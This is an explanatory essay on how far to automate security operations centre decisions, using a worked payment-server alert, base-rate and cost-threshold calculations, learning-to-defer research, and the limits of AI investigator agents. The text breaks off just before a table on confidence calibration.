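# Removing humans from ambiguous, high-cost security decisions

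## Security decisions and who has authority over them

A security decision is a judgment about whether a sign of danger is real and what to do if it is. Airport screeners, radar crews and people who watch school cameras all make such decisions. In computer security, they are mainly the job of the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Machines have always done part of this work, because a large network produces more activity than people can read, but they now do much more of the judging too. This raises the question of which decisions a machine should make without human approval, especially when the evidence is unclear and a mistake would do serious harm.

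### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that at 2:40 in the morning an administrator's account logs in to a retailer's network from a country it has never logged in from before. A few minutes later, the account starts a remote-control tool on the server that processes card payments. The tool is ordinary commercial software that both support staff and intruders use to operate machines from a distance.

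The first step is to **detect**. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, which includes every login attempt. An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the rules that protect them. Detection software compares events with a set of rules. In this case two rules match, one for administrators in new countries and one for remote-control tools on payment systems, so the software raises an alert, a notice that something may be an attack. Most alerts turn out not to be attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for a rule that correctly matches a suspicious pattern when the activity behind it is legitimate.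 Only checking the local context can show that the activity is legitimate.

To **investigate** is to collect that context. The investigator finds out whether the administrator is travelling, whether the login passed a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, whether anyone has scheduled maintenance on the payment server, and what the tool did once it was running. The answers are spread across several systems, and getting one or two of them may require waking the administrator.

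The next step is the **verdict**, the judgment that the alert is a real threat (malicious) or harmless (benign). Last, someone or something has to **act**. After a malicious verdict, the usual first move is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Here that would mean disabling the account or cutting the payment server off the network. After a benign verdict, the action is to close the alert.

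An organisation can automate any of these steps without automating the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions, each with its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. These functions match the four steps only loosely. Investigation involves both acquiring and analysing information, and a verdict is not yet a choice of action, since an analyst can be sure that the login is hostile and still hesitate to take down the payment server. But a description of how automated a system is still needs to cover each step separately.

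The retailer could automate detection and leave everything else to the night shift, or have a machine investigate and an analyst judge. It could even automate the action with almost no investigation, through a rule that disables any administrator account that logs in from a new country. Microsoft's Defender XDR, a widely sold security product, separates these steps. An alert can start an automated investigation, which labels each piece of evidence as malicious, suspicious or no threats found. The customer configures whether remedies such as isolating a device then go ahead automatically or wait for the security team's approval.

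### Wrong verdicts and unclear ones

A wrong verdict can be a false positive, which treats harmless activity as a threat, or a false negative, or miss, which treats a threat as harmless. The two errors rarely do equal harm. If the administrator was on holiday and logged in from a hotel after a call about failing payments, a malicious verdict would be a false positive. Containment would then cut off the retailer's payment server and prevent the administrator from repairing it. If a criminal had bought the administrator's password and used it to log in, a benign verdict would be a false negative, and the intruder would keep access to the server.

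An attack and ordinary activity can leave much the same records: a correct password, a foreign address, an odd hour and a legitimate tool. A case is ambiguous when the available evidence fits both. This ambiguity depends on what evidence the investigator has. There is a fact about who was typing, and a maintenance booking or a phone call might reveal it.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts in a working security operations centre, where human analysts close the tickets. On seven tickets, the companion drafted "malicious" and the analyst chose "benign". The companion was clearly wrong on one. The other six were ambiguous, and five of those depended on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had flagged its traffic as malicious.

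### Who may decide

Decision authority is the right to make a verdict final, or to carry out an action, without anyone else's consent. Organisations divide it among people whether or not they use AI. NIST says that an incident response policy usually states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. If an outside firm does the monitoring, the contract should specify what that firm may do on the customer's behalf. An analyst on the night shift may therefore be certain about the login and still need a director's approval to act.

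Once a machine can judge and act, there are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | The payment server at 2:50 a.m. | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | The machine raises an alert; an analyst investigates, judges and acts | Nothing happens |
| A machine proposes and a person approves | The machine recommends cutting the server off, and waits | The server stays connected |
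| A machine acts and a person can stop it | The machine cuts the server off and tells the analyst, who can reverse the step | The server stays cut off |
| A machine acts alone | The machine cuts the server off or closes the alert, and asks nobody | The machine's decision stands |

The right-hand column matters most because there's a good chance nobody will respond at 2:50 in the morning. Without a response, a machine that needs approval does nothing, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a "semi-automation" setting for Defender for Endpoint under which actions on files wait for approval and lapse after seven days, which has the same effect as a rejection. Under "full automation", the software acts at once, and staff can review the history and undo actions. In a company where nobody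 checks the history, the software acts without human oversight, even though staff formally have the power to overrule it.

Authority can also vary with what is at stake. One of Microsoft's intermediate settings requires approval only for files in core folders, such as the operating system's, and lets the software act without approval elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, chosen according to the complexity and risk of each task.

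Organizations can easily transfer authority without much debate. In January 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that the default for customers who had opted into public previews would change from requiring approval for any remedy to applying remedies automatically. Customers who kept the default would let software make decisions that had previously required a person's approval.

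The name of a setting can also be misleading. Microsoft also sells automatic attack disruption, which contains devices and accounts during an attack. It runs without manual approval even on devices at the "semi" level, and to exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to switch them to "no automated response". The retailer's payment server could therefore be isolated without anyone's approval, even though the retailer's configuration is set to "semi". Anyone assessing who currently has authority has to check what each setting permits for each action.

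### From scripts to agents

Early security operations centres gathered logs in one place, matched them against fixed rules and left the rest to people. Mohsin and colleagues recount that the next generation of tools added playbooks, which are scripts that run a set response when certain conditions hold, such as blocking an address, isolating a computer or revoking a user's access. A playbook follows only the steps its author wrote. If nobody included the holiday calendar, the script will never check it, even when the decision depends on it, as in the payment-server case. Tsegai and colleagues see the same limit in earlier automated analysis generally, which does not decide what further information to gather when the evidence is insufficient. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can choose its next search based on the last result, then close the alert or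 escalate it to a person.

How common such agents are in 2026 depends heavily on what one counts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. The survey found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% of all respondents have made them part of a defined workflow. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, Kohgadai (2026) reports that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their security operations centre and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Kelly (2026) puts the share using AI for autonomous investigations at 39%.

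The last two figures come from Prophet Security and Dropzone AI respectively, which both sell such agents. According to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, the market analysts at Gartner put stand-alone agents that work across a customer's security tools at only 1% to 5% of their market, and AI assistants embedded in existing products at 20% to 50%. Gartner also warns of "agent washing", which means calling any AI feature an agent. Much of the gap between Gartner's low figure and the vendors' figures probably comes from different definitions, and vendors' surveys may also reach people who are already interested. The low figure seems the better guide to stand-alone agents, and the higher ones to AI that takes some part in investigations.

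Use of AI agents grew 118% over the year and use of AI co-pilots grew 145%, according to The Hacker News (2026), which draws on the SOC-CMM 2026 report. However, only about 10% of respondents said that AI had delivered excellent value.

Most users still don't let AI carry out security actions. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 13% limit it to reading and sorting alerts, and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself, and 13% extend that to medium-risk ones. None reported full, unsupervised autonomy. A separate SANS survey of 536 professionals found similar caution. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, SANS instructor Matt Bromiley says practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that a threat is real.

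### Closing an alert is also an action

Kohgadai's survey found no full autonomy, but only 57% of the AI users in it require a person to review every verdict before an alert closes. The other 43% may let AI close at least some alerts without human review. The two findings are compatible only if closing an alert does not count as acting, and many people do seem to regard it as paperwork after the real decision.

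If a machine wrongly closes the retailer's payment-server alert at 2:45, an intruder keeps the server and nobody on the morning shift learns that there was a question. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. People would notice a mistaken isolation, because payments fail and shops start calling. Dropzone AI says the worst failure an agent can have is to find a real threat benign, even though the company has commercial reasons to play this down. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, draws on the breach of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, to argue that agents should pass practical tests before they may close any alerts.

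Two other practices resemble automatic closure, in which a machine judges an alert benign and closes it without a person seeing it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that remove alerts from the queue before any analyst looks, because a model rates them as very likely harmless. Switching off a detection rule in effect closes a whole class of alerts in advance, and 40% of Kohgadai's respondents have done this, or say they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the rule's alerts. A list of what machines may do alone omits all three practices if it mentions only isolating computers and disabling accounts.

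### Two ways to get the division wrong

A design is over-automated if it lets software decide cases that are ambiguous and where a mistake would do serious harm. The retailer's design would be over-automated if its software either isolated the payment server or closed the alert based on the login records alone. Automatically quarantining known malware on one laptop doesn't meet this definition, because the case is clear and a mistake would do little harm. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating this kind of containment while still letting incident handlers choose containment measures manually.

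An over-human design sends people more decisions than they can make well or in time. Suppose the retailer requires human approval for everything. The payment-server alert now waits behind a hundred others for the one analyst on duty, who either doesn't reach it until six or approves the machine's suggestion after a glance because the last fifty were fine. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Here, the analyst has gone from investigating alerts to routinely approving the machine's suggestions.

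This kind of overload appears to be common. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, and its figure leaves 63% of alerts uninvestigated. Kelly reports 55% from Dropzone AI's survey, and Kohgadai gives an average of 28%. These figures differ widely, and all three come from vendors that sell a remedy, so none deserves much weight as a measurement. Still, even the lowest means that more than a quarter of alerts get no investigation. An uninvestigated alert helps an intruder on the payment server as much as a benign verdict would.

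An organisation can make both errors at once. The retailer might require an analyst's approval before its software deletes a suspicious file from a temporary folder, yet let the same software close alerts about administrators without human review. Its analysts would then spend the night approving deletions and never see the payment-server alert.

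## What a wrong decision costs, and when asking a person pays

The retailer's night analyst can't examine every alert, so someone has to decide which ones a person should examine. That depends on how likely an alert is to be a real attack, how much harm each mistake would do, and how much better a person would judge the alert than the machine. Even rough estimates of these are enough to decide many cases.

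### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day, 100 of which belong to attacks. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because 999,900 events are harmless, it raises about 1,000 false alerts along with 99 true ones. An analyst who opens one of these alerts will find an attack about 9% of the time.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats before anyone looks at the evidence. Here it is 1 in 10,000. People tend to ignore it when they judge probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer security, using the example of a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even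 if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson had to assume these figures. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured them at an American supercomputing centre, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Few of the rest were plain errors. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were real attacks that failed. The base rate therefore depends heavily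 on whether failed attempts count as attacks. They mostly shouldn't count when deciding whether to shut something down, because ignoring an attack that has already failed does little harm. The centre runs an unusually open network, so other organisations' figures will differ. However, Ndichu and colleagues also regard the base rate as a main cause of alert fatigue today.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a security system when attacks are rare. In the million-event example, the detector makes 1,001 mistakes and is right 99.9% of the time. Software that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would be right 99.99% of the time because its only mistakes would be the 100 attacks it missed.

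The 9% is the probability before anyone investigates. With 99 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, the odds that an alert is true are about 1 to 10. If the investigator finds something ten times as common in attacks as in ordinary work, the odds become roughly even. A finding a little over four times as common raises the probability to 30%. The finding must be new evidence, since a sign that always accompanies the original alert adds nothing.

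A machine's score may need a similar correction. Suppose a vendor trains a model on data in which half the cases are attacks, and the model gives an alert a score of 90%. In a queue where one case in 100 is an attack, an alert with that score has about an 8% chance of being an attack. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general conversion, which holds if attacks look the same in the training data and the queue, and harmless cases do too. A buyer who treats the 90% as the probability of an attack could shut down many healthy systems.

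### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *a* the cost of acting needlessly, and *m* the cost of missing an attack. Acting is a mistake only when the activity is harmless, so its expected cost, the average over many similar cases, is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Ignoring the alert is a mistake only when the attack is real, which gives an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Acting is cheaper when

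(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *m*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

Suppose isolating an employee's laptop needlessly costs €200 in lost work, and missing an attack on it costs €50,000. The threshold is 200 / 50,200, or 0.4%, so the retailer should isolate the laptop even when the alert is 99% likely to be false. For the payment server, suppose isolating it needlessly costs €400,000 in lost sales and missing an attack costs €1,000,000. The threshold is then 29%. An alert with the 9% probability from the earlier example would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

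It can make sense to act on something that probably isn't true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one. The probability of fraud at which the bank should refuse depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which is an easy mistake to make with the payment server. Cutting it off loses €400,000 of sales whether or not there is an attack, so *m* has to be the extra loss from ignoring a real attack instead of stopping it. Here *m* is €1,000,000, which means the attack would do €1,400,000 of damage in total. If the total were only €1,000,000, stopping the attack would save €600,000 after the lost sales, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

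Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the same threshold on public network data, assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9%. One of their two detection models missed 27,400 attacks at the usual 50% threshold and 77 at the 9% threshold, while its false alarms rose from about 12,000 to 18,000. The lower threshold doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also corrected the model's probabilities before applying it. Their data also contained tens of thousands of attacks, so false alarms would matter much more on a network where attacks are rare.

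In their simulation, "acting" meant passing the alert to an analyst. The scoring counted every attack that reached an analyst as caught, although real analysts take time and make mistakes.

### Adding a person to the calculation

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejecting a case instead of classifying it, now often called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of *c*, the machine should answer when the probability of one class is above 1 − *c* or below *c*, and decline in between. With *c* at 0.2, it would decide cases above 80% or below 20% and hand the rest to a person.

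Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining to decide and doesn't model what happens to the case afterwards. With unequal costs and a price of €100 per question, the same reasoning would mean sending a person every payment-server alert with a probability between 0.01% and 99.98%. This would make sense only if the person answered instantly and was never wrong.

Research on "learning to defer", which trains a system to choose between its own answer and a person's, accounts for the person's mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, which criticised the earlier approach for ignoring how well the human performs. Under the resulting rule, as given in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026), the machine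 should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking.

In security, an attack can also continue while the person is deciding. The expected cost of asking is then

*r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a* + *p* × [*g* × *m* + (1 − *g*) × *d*].

Here *r* is the cost of the person's time, *f* is the share of harmless cases in which the person acts needlessly, *g* is the share of attacks the person misses, and *d* is the damage an attack does before the person stops it. The damage *d* applies only to attacks the person catches, because *m* already includes all the damage from a missed one.

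Suppose the payment-server alert has a 30% chance of being real. Acting at once has an expected cost of 0.7 × €400,000, or €280,000, and ignoring the alert costs 0.3 × €1,000,000, or €300,000. Now suppose the retailer can ask an analyst who costs €100 and is wrong 10% of the time on both attacks and harmless cases. During the wait, an attack would do €60,000 of damage. The cost of asking has four parts:

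- the analyst's time: €100
- needless shutdowns: 0.7 × 0.1 × €400,000 = €28,000
- missed attacks: 0.3 × 0.1 × €1,000,000 = €30,000
- damage during the wait: 0.3 × 0.9 × €60,000 = €16,200

The total is about €74,000, roughly a quarter of what either immediate decision would cost. The analyst's pay hardly affects it.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and for a case where waiting does much more damage. All figures are expected costs for the payment server, rounded to the nearest thousand euros.

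| Probability of attack | Act at once | Ignore | Ask, if the wait does €60,000 of damage | Ask, if the wait does €900,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €396,000 | €10,000 | €41,000 | €49,000 |
| 10% | €360,000 | €100,000 | €52,000 | €127,000 |
| 30% | €280,000 | €300,000 | €74,000 | €301,000 |
| 60% | €160,000 | €600,000 | €109,000 | €562,000 |
| 90% | €40,000 | €900,000 | €143,000 | €823,000 |

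### Where a person's judgment is worth most

With the shorter wait, asking the analyst is the cheapest choice when the chance of an attack is between about 4.5% and 70%. Outside that range, asking makes things worse. At 1%, the reason is again the base rate, which affects people's verdicts as well as machines'. In 1,000 such cases, the analyst would stop nine of the ten attacks but would also shut the server down needlessly 99 times. At 90%, asking even an analyst who never made a mistake would cost more than acting at once, because of the damage attacks would do during the wait.

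Near the threshold, though, even a poor judge is useful. At 30%, asking remains the cheapest option until the person is wrong about 47% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The evidence so far gives almost no reason to prefer acting or ignoring, so a little more information is worth a lot. But the relevant error rate is the analyst's rate on this kind of alert, which could be well above their average because cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people.

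Whether to ask a person depends on the potential damage as well as the probability that the alert is real. Suppose the same analyst reviews the laptop alert, and an attack would do €3,000 of damage during the wait. Asking then saves at most about €49, at the laptop's threshold, compared with about €213,000 at the server's threshold. If the laptop alert is 30% likely to be real, asking costs about €2,400 and isolating the laptop immediately costs €140, so a company that requires approval for every laptop loses money on alerts like this one.

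A price of €100 per question also assumes that the analyst has nothing more valuable to do. If a laptop question keeps the analyst away from the payment server, the cost of asking includes whatever goes wrong with the server in the meantime. Alves and colleagues designed a system for this problem. It estimates how likely each person is to be right on each case, then assigns the whole batch to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's capacity. On financial fraud alerts, it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine fraud analysts were simulated, so the result is better evidence for the method than for how much a real team would save.

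In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that reviewing every alert is not the best policy for detecting attacks. In their model, software acts automatically on any alert that no person reviews, and the reviewer misses 10% of attacks. Raising the share of alerts reviewed from 12% to 100% cuts needless actions from 12.6% of harmless events to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5% because the reviewer wrongly dismisses some real attacks.

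Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs, which their comparison leaves out. If 2% of events are attacks, as they assume, full review of 10,000 events would miss about 17 more attacks and avoid about 1,170 needless actions. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay and the wait, full review is worthwhile if a missed attack costs less than about 68 needless actions. A missed attack costs as much as 2.5 needless actions on the payment server and 250 on the laptop, so a person should review everything on the server and the software should act alone on the laptop.

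A person's error rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% to about 72% over a single morning. A similar decline in the retailer's analyst would add about €31,000 to the cost of asking at 30%. Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks the expert's recent results and stops deferring when the expert is doing worse than the machine.

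### When the wait costs more than the mistake

In the last column of the table, an attack does €900,000 of damage before the analyst stops it. At a 30% probability of attack, asking costs about €301,000, which is €21,000 more than acting at once and slightly more than ignoring the alert. When waiting does this much damage, asking is not the best choice at any probability, because too little is left to save by the time the analyst answers.

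At 30%, the break-even point is about €822,000 of damage during the wait. Below that, the retailer should ask a person. The limit is high because isolating the payment server immediately is expensive. For a system that is cheap to isolate, asking becomes a mistake at a much lower level of damage.

The calculation also assumes that someone answers, which may not happen at 2:50 in the morning. If nobody does and the server stays connected, asking has the same result as ignoring the alert. When the probability of an attack is 30%, acting and ignoring cost nearly the same, so asking is worthwhile even if the chance of an answer is only about 9%. At 60%, the chance of an answer has to be about 90%, because silence would leave a probable attack running. An organisation that wants people to decide how to respond to more likely attacks therefore has to make sure that someone is available, or choose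 a default other than doing nothing.

Delay can begin before anyone asks a question. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a person who can hand a long task to an AI agent and later take it back. They point out that if the person notices problems late, incidents can pile up before the takeover, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. Their model leaves this effect out and assumes the person sees incidents promptly. The delay for a security alert should likewise be counted from when the attack starts doing damage, which may be well before the analyst opens the case.

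Sometimes it is better to choose the length of the wait deliberately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Like asking a person, waiting lets any attack continue in the meantime.

### Costs that are hard to put in the formula

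An expected cost is an average, which is a good guide when a loss on one case can be made up on another. Some losses can't be made up. The retailer can reconnect a server it cut off by mistake, but it can't retrieve card numbers that a thief has published. Expected cost also doesn't show whether a single loss would ruin the company. A 1% chance of losing €50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €500,000, but only the €50 million loss would bankrupt a company worth €30 million.

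*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting the points at which humans decide according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This is a good reason to require a person's approval before software wipes a disk. But irreversibility can also be a reason to act quickly. If disconnecting a server would prevent an attack from doing permanent harm, waiting for approval could let that harm happen.

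The retailer's figures also leave out harm to other people unless somebody adds it. Suppose a missed attack would cost cardholders €600,000 that the retailer never has to repay. Including that loss raises *m* to €1,600,000 and lowers the threshold from 29% to 20%. At 25%, ignoring the alert would save the retailer money at its customers' expense. Harm to others can also raise the threshold. If the server handled prescriptions too, a needless shutdown might leave patients without medicine. Elkan notes that costs don't have to be money, but comparing these harms still requires a common scale.

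Often nobody knows the costs of errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice, and that cost-based methods need information people usually lack. It proposes a method that limits how often the machine may decline to decide, so nobody has to assign a cost to each error.

A range of estimates can still be useful. Suppose the retailer knows only that a missed attack on the payment server would cost between €300,000 and €5 million. The threshold for acting could then be anywhere from 7% to 57%, so a 30% chance of an attack doesn't settle whether to act or ignore the alert. But asking the analyst is cheapest at both ends of the range. At the low end it costs about €53,000, against €90,000 for ignoring the alert. At the high end it costs about €194,000, against €280,000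 for acting at once. If the choice is only between acting and ignoring, acting is better at 30% when a missed attack would cost more than about €933,000. Managers may find it easier to say whether the loss would exceed that figure than to estimate the loss exactly.

### One mistake on ten thousand machines

The calculations so far assume that each alert is separate from the others. This is risky when software makes the decisions, because one program may apply the same rules to thousands of machines.

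Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and its security software has a 1% chance of wrongly isolating each one in a given month, at a cost of €200 per laptop. If the mistakes are independent, the software wrongly isolates about 100 laptops a month, which costs about €20,000. A month with more than 140 wrongly isolated laptops, costing over €28,000, would be very rare. Now suppose the mistakes all have one cause, such as a faulty update, with a 1% chance each month of isolating every laptop at once. The average cost is still €20,000 a month, but a month in which this happens costs €2 million.

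Even that figure is probably too low. The €200 might represent one lost working day, which is reasonable when the support team has 100 laptops to restore. If the team can restore 200 a day, 10,000 laptops will take 50 working days and the average employee will wait about 25, which raises the loss to about €51 million. The monthly average is no longer the same either, since a 1% chance of losing €51 million has an expected cost of €510,000.

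A needless isolation now costs about €5,100 per laptop. If the cost of a missed attack stays at €50,000 per laptop, the threshold for acting rises from 0.4% to about 9%. Evidence that justifies isolating one laptop may therefore not justify isolating all of them, and a rule that evaluates each laptop separately cannot account for this.

Missed attacks can share a cause too. If the retailer's software wrongly treats a particular remote-control tool as harmless, it will close that alert in every shop, and an intruder who discovers the gap can use it repeatedly. Mistakes by AI agents may also cluster in time. Yan and colleagues compared ways of predicting agents' errors and failures, and found that predictions improved when they took into account the agent's recent errors and failures. The evidence is preliminary, and one of the two tests contained only 52 incidents. If the pattern holds, an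 agent that has just made a mistake deserves closer supervision on its next few decisions.

A human check catches more attacks only if the person and the machine make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. In the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, three layers of detection without AI catch 95% of attacks if their failures are independent, but only about 72%, the same as the best single layer, if their failures overlap completely. The researchers acknowledge that real attacks often evade several layers at once. An analyst who reads only a machine's summary of the payment-server alert can likewise repeat the machine's mistakes; for example, if the machine never checked for a maintenance booking, the analyst won't see one.

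## Why some cases cannot be settled from the evidence

The calculation for the payment server started with a probability of attack, such as 30%. For most alerts, investigation moves that probability towards 0% or 100%. In some cases it stays in between however long anyone investigates, usually because the records don't contain the facts that would change it.

### Records that fit both stories

An intruder using the administrator's password and remote-control tool leaves much the same records as the administrator. These records are about equally common in attacks and in ordinary work, so if the chance of an attack was 30% before investigators found them, it is still about 30% afterward, and finding fifty more of the same kind would not change it. A long investigation can therefore look thorough without making the verdict more likely to be correct.

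Telling an attack from legitimate activity often depends on a fact that no security log contains, such as an approved change, a business trip or a phone call about failing payments. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators, describes a new service appearing on ten servers at once. The software needs to compare this with an installation request, but if staff usually install first and mention it afterwards, there is nothing to compare it with. Antipov expects the software either to send staff endless queries or, one day, to mistake a real attack for engineers at work. A better model wouldn't help much, because the cause is how the company manages its changes.

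Records can also be wrong. Antipov mentions servers whose clocks run slow and others that record local time without a time zone. If the payment server's clock were an hour behind, the remote-control tool would seem to have started before the login that made it possible, and an investigator might conclude that the two events were unrelated.

New kinds of attack are also hard to judge, because base rates and detection scores come from past cases and a new method has none. The software compares the new method with whatever it most resembles, which may be harmless.

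### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the investigator searches the payment server's network log for connections to unfamiliar addresses and finds none. An attack would leave such a record 90% of the time, and ordinary maintenance never would. If the log was working, the empty search lowers the chance of an attack from 30% to about 4%, and ignoring the alert then has the lowest expected loss. If the server stopped sending logs last week, the search would have found nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the chance is still 30%. If the investigator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the chance is about 19%.

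Mistaking the second situation for the first matters because, at 30%, ignoring the alert costs about four times as much as asking the analyst.

AI agents seem prone to treating an empty search result as evidence that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues gave five types of agent a set of alerts and let them search the surrounding records. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five types dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that belonged to attacks. But a search can find nothing because the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Four of the five types also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissal ends the inquiry. The attacks all came from one recorded scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts concerned two kinds of website scanning, so the 88% figure may not hold for other attacks.

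### What a person can add

Some ambiguity disappears once somebody gets the right piece of evidence. In these cases, a person's advantage over software is mostly better access to that evidence. The analyst can call the administrator, or ask a shop manager whether card payments really were failing that night. If the missing fact is in a change calendar, the retailer should connect the calendar to the software, since looking up a scheduled change takes no human judgment.

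The analyst has to call a phone number the company already had on file, because an intruder who controls the administrator's account will receive any message sent to it and reply that everything is fine.

Reviewing the same records again is a poor substitute for gathering new ones. Tsegai and colleagues tested one agent that reviews its own decision before finishing, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. A second agent, which writes and answers its own checking questions, corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. The researchers found that these reviews often reinterpreted evidence the agent already had. They propose instead a design in which a separate judge can send a case back for more searching when something important is missing. That seems the right response to this kind of ambiguity, although their test contained only recorded logs, with no administrator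 to contact.

Some ambiguity will remain whatever anyone does. The server may have overwritten the relevant log, or the evidence may arrive only after the decision. In other cases, what happened is clear but the motive isn't. An administrator who copies the customer database a week before leaving for a competitor might be stealing it or conscientiously making a backup. Asking won't help much, because a thief would also say it was a backup.

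A person who can't tell whether an attack is under way may still know something that settles what to do. Suppose a manager points out that the shops are shut at 3 a.m., so isolating the payment server until morning would cost €40,000 instead of €400,000. An attack left alone would still do €1,400,000 of damage in total, so stopping it now would save €1,360,000, and the threshold for acting falls to 40,000 / 1,400,000, or about 3%. At a 30% chance of attack, isolating the server immediately has an expected cost of €28,000, compared with about €60,000 for waiting for the analyst's verdict. The decision is now easy, even though nobody has learned more about who logged in. The manager could also write this information down in advance, so that nobody has to call at 3 a.m.

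People also notice coincidences. An analyst might remember that the administrator resigned yesterday, or that a neighbouring retailer had trouble with the same tool last month. Such a coincidence is useful when an attack would explain it and ordinary work wouldn't. But anyone who looks for coincidences after an alert will find some, so they need the same test as any other evidence.

Sometimes the disagreement is about a rule, such as how much an internet address's clean reputation should count. A senior analyst can decide that once, for all such alerts, and should probably do so before the next one arrives.

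A person adds nothing when they see the same records as the machine, have nobody to ring and know no more about the business. The night shift at an outside monitoring firm may often be in this position. If the evidence is balanced, such a person is guessing and will be wrong about half the time. With a 30% chance of attack on the payment server, asking someone who guesses costs about €299,000, which is more than isolating the server would cost.

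### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

Many systems attach a confidence score to each verdict, and a developer could send people only the cases with low scores. Whether this works depends on how the score is produced. A developer can prompt a language model to state its confidence, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) does with a whole number between 0 and 100. The model generates "95" the same way it generates any other text, so answers with that score are not guaranteed to be right 95% of the time. A developer can instead use the probability the model computes for its answer, but that also needs checking.

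A score is calibrated if it matches how often verdicts with that score are correct, so that 95% of verdicts scored 95% are right. Checking this requires past cases whose true outcome is known. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 verdicts.

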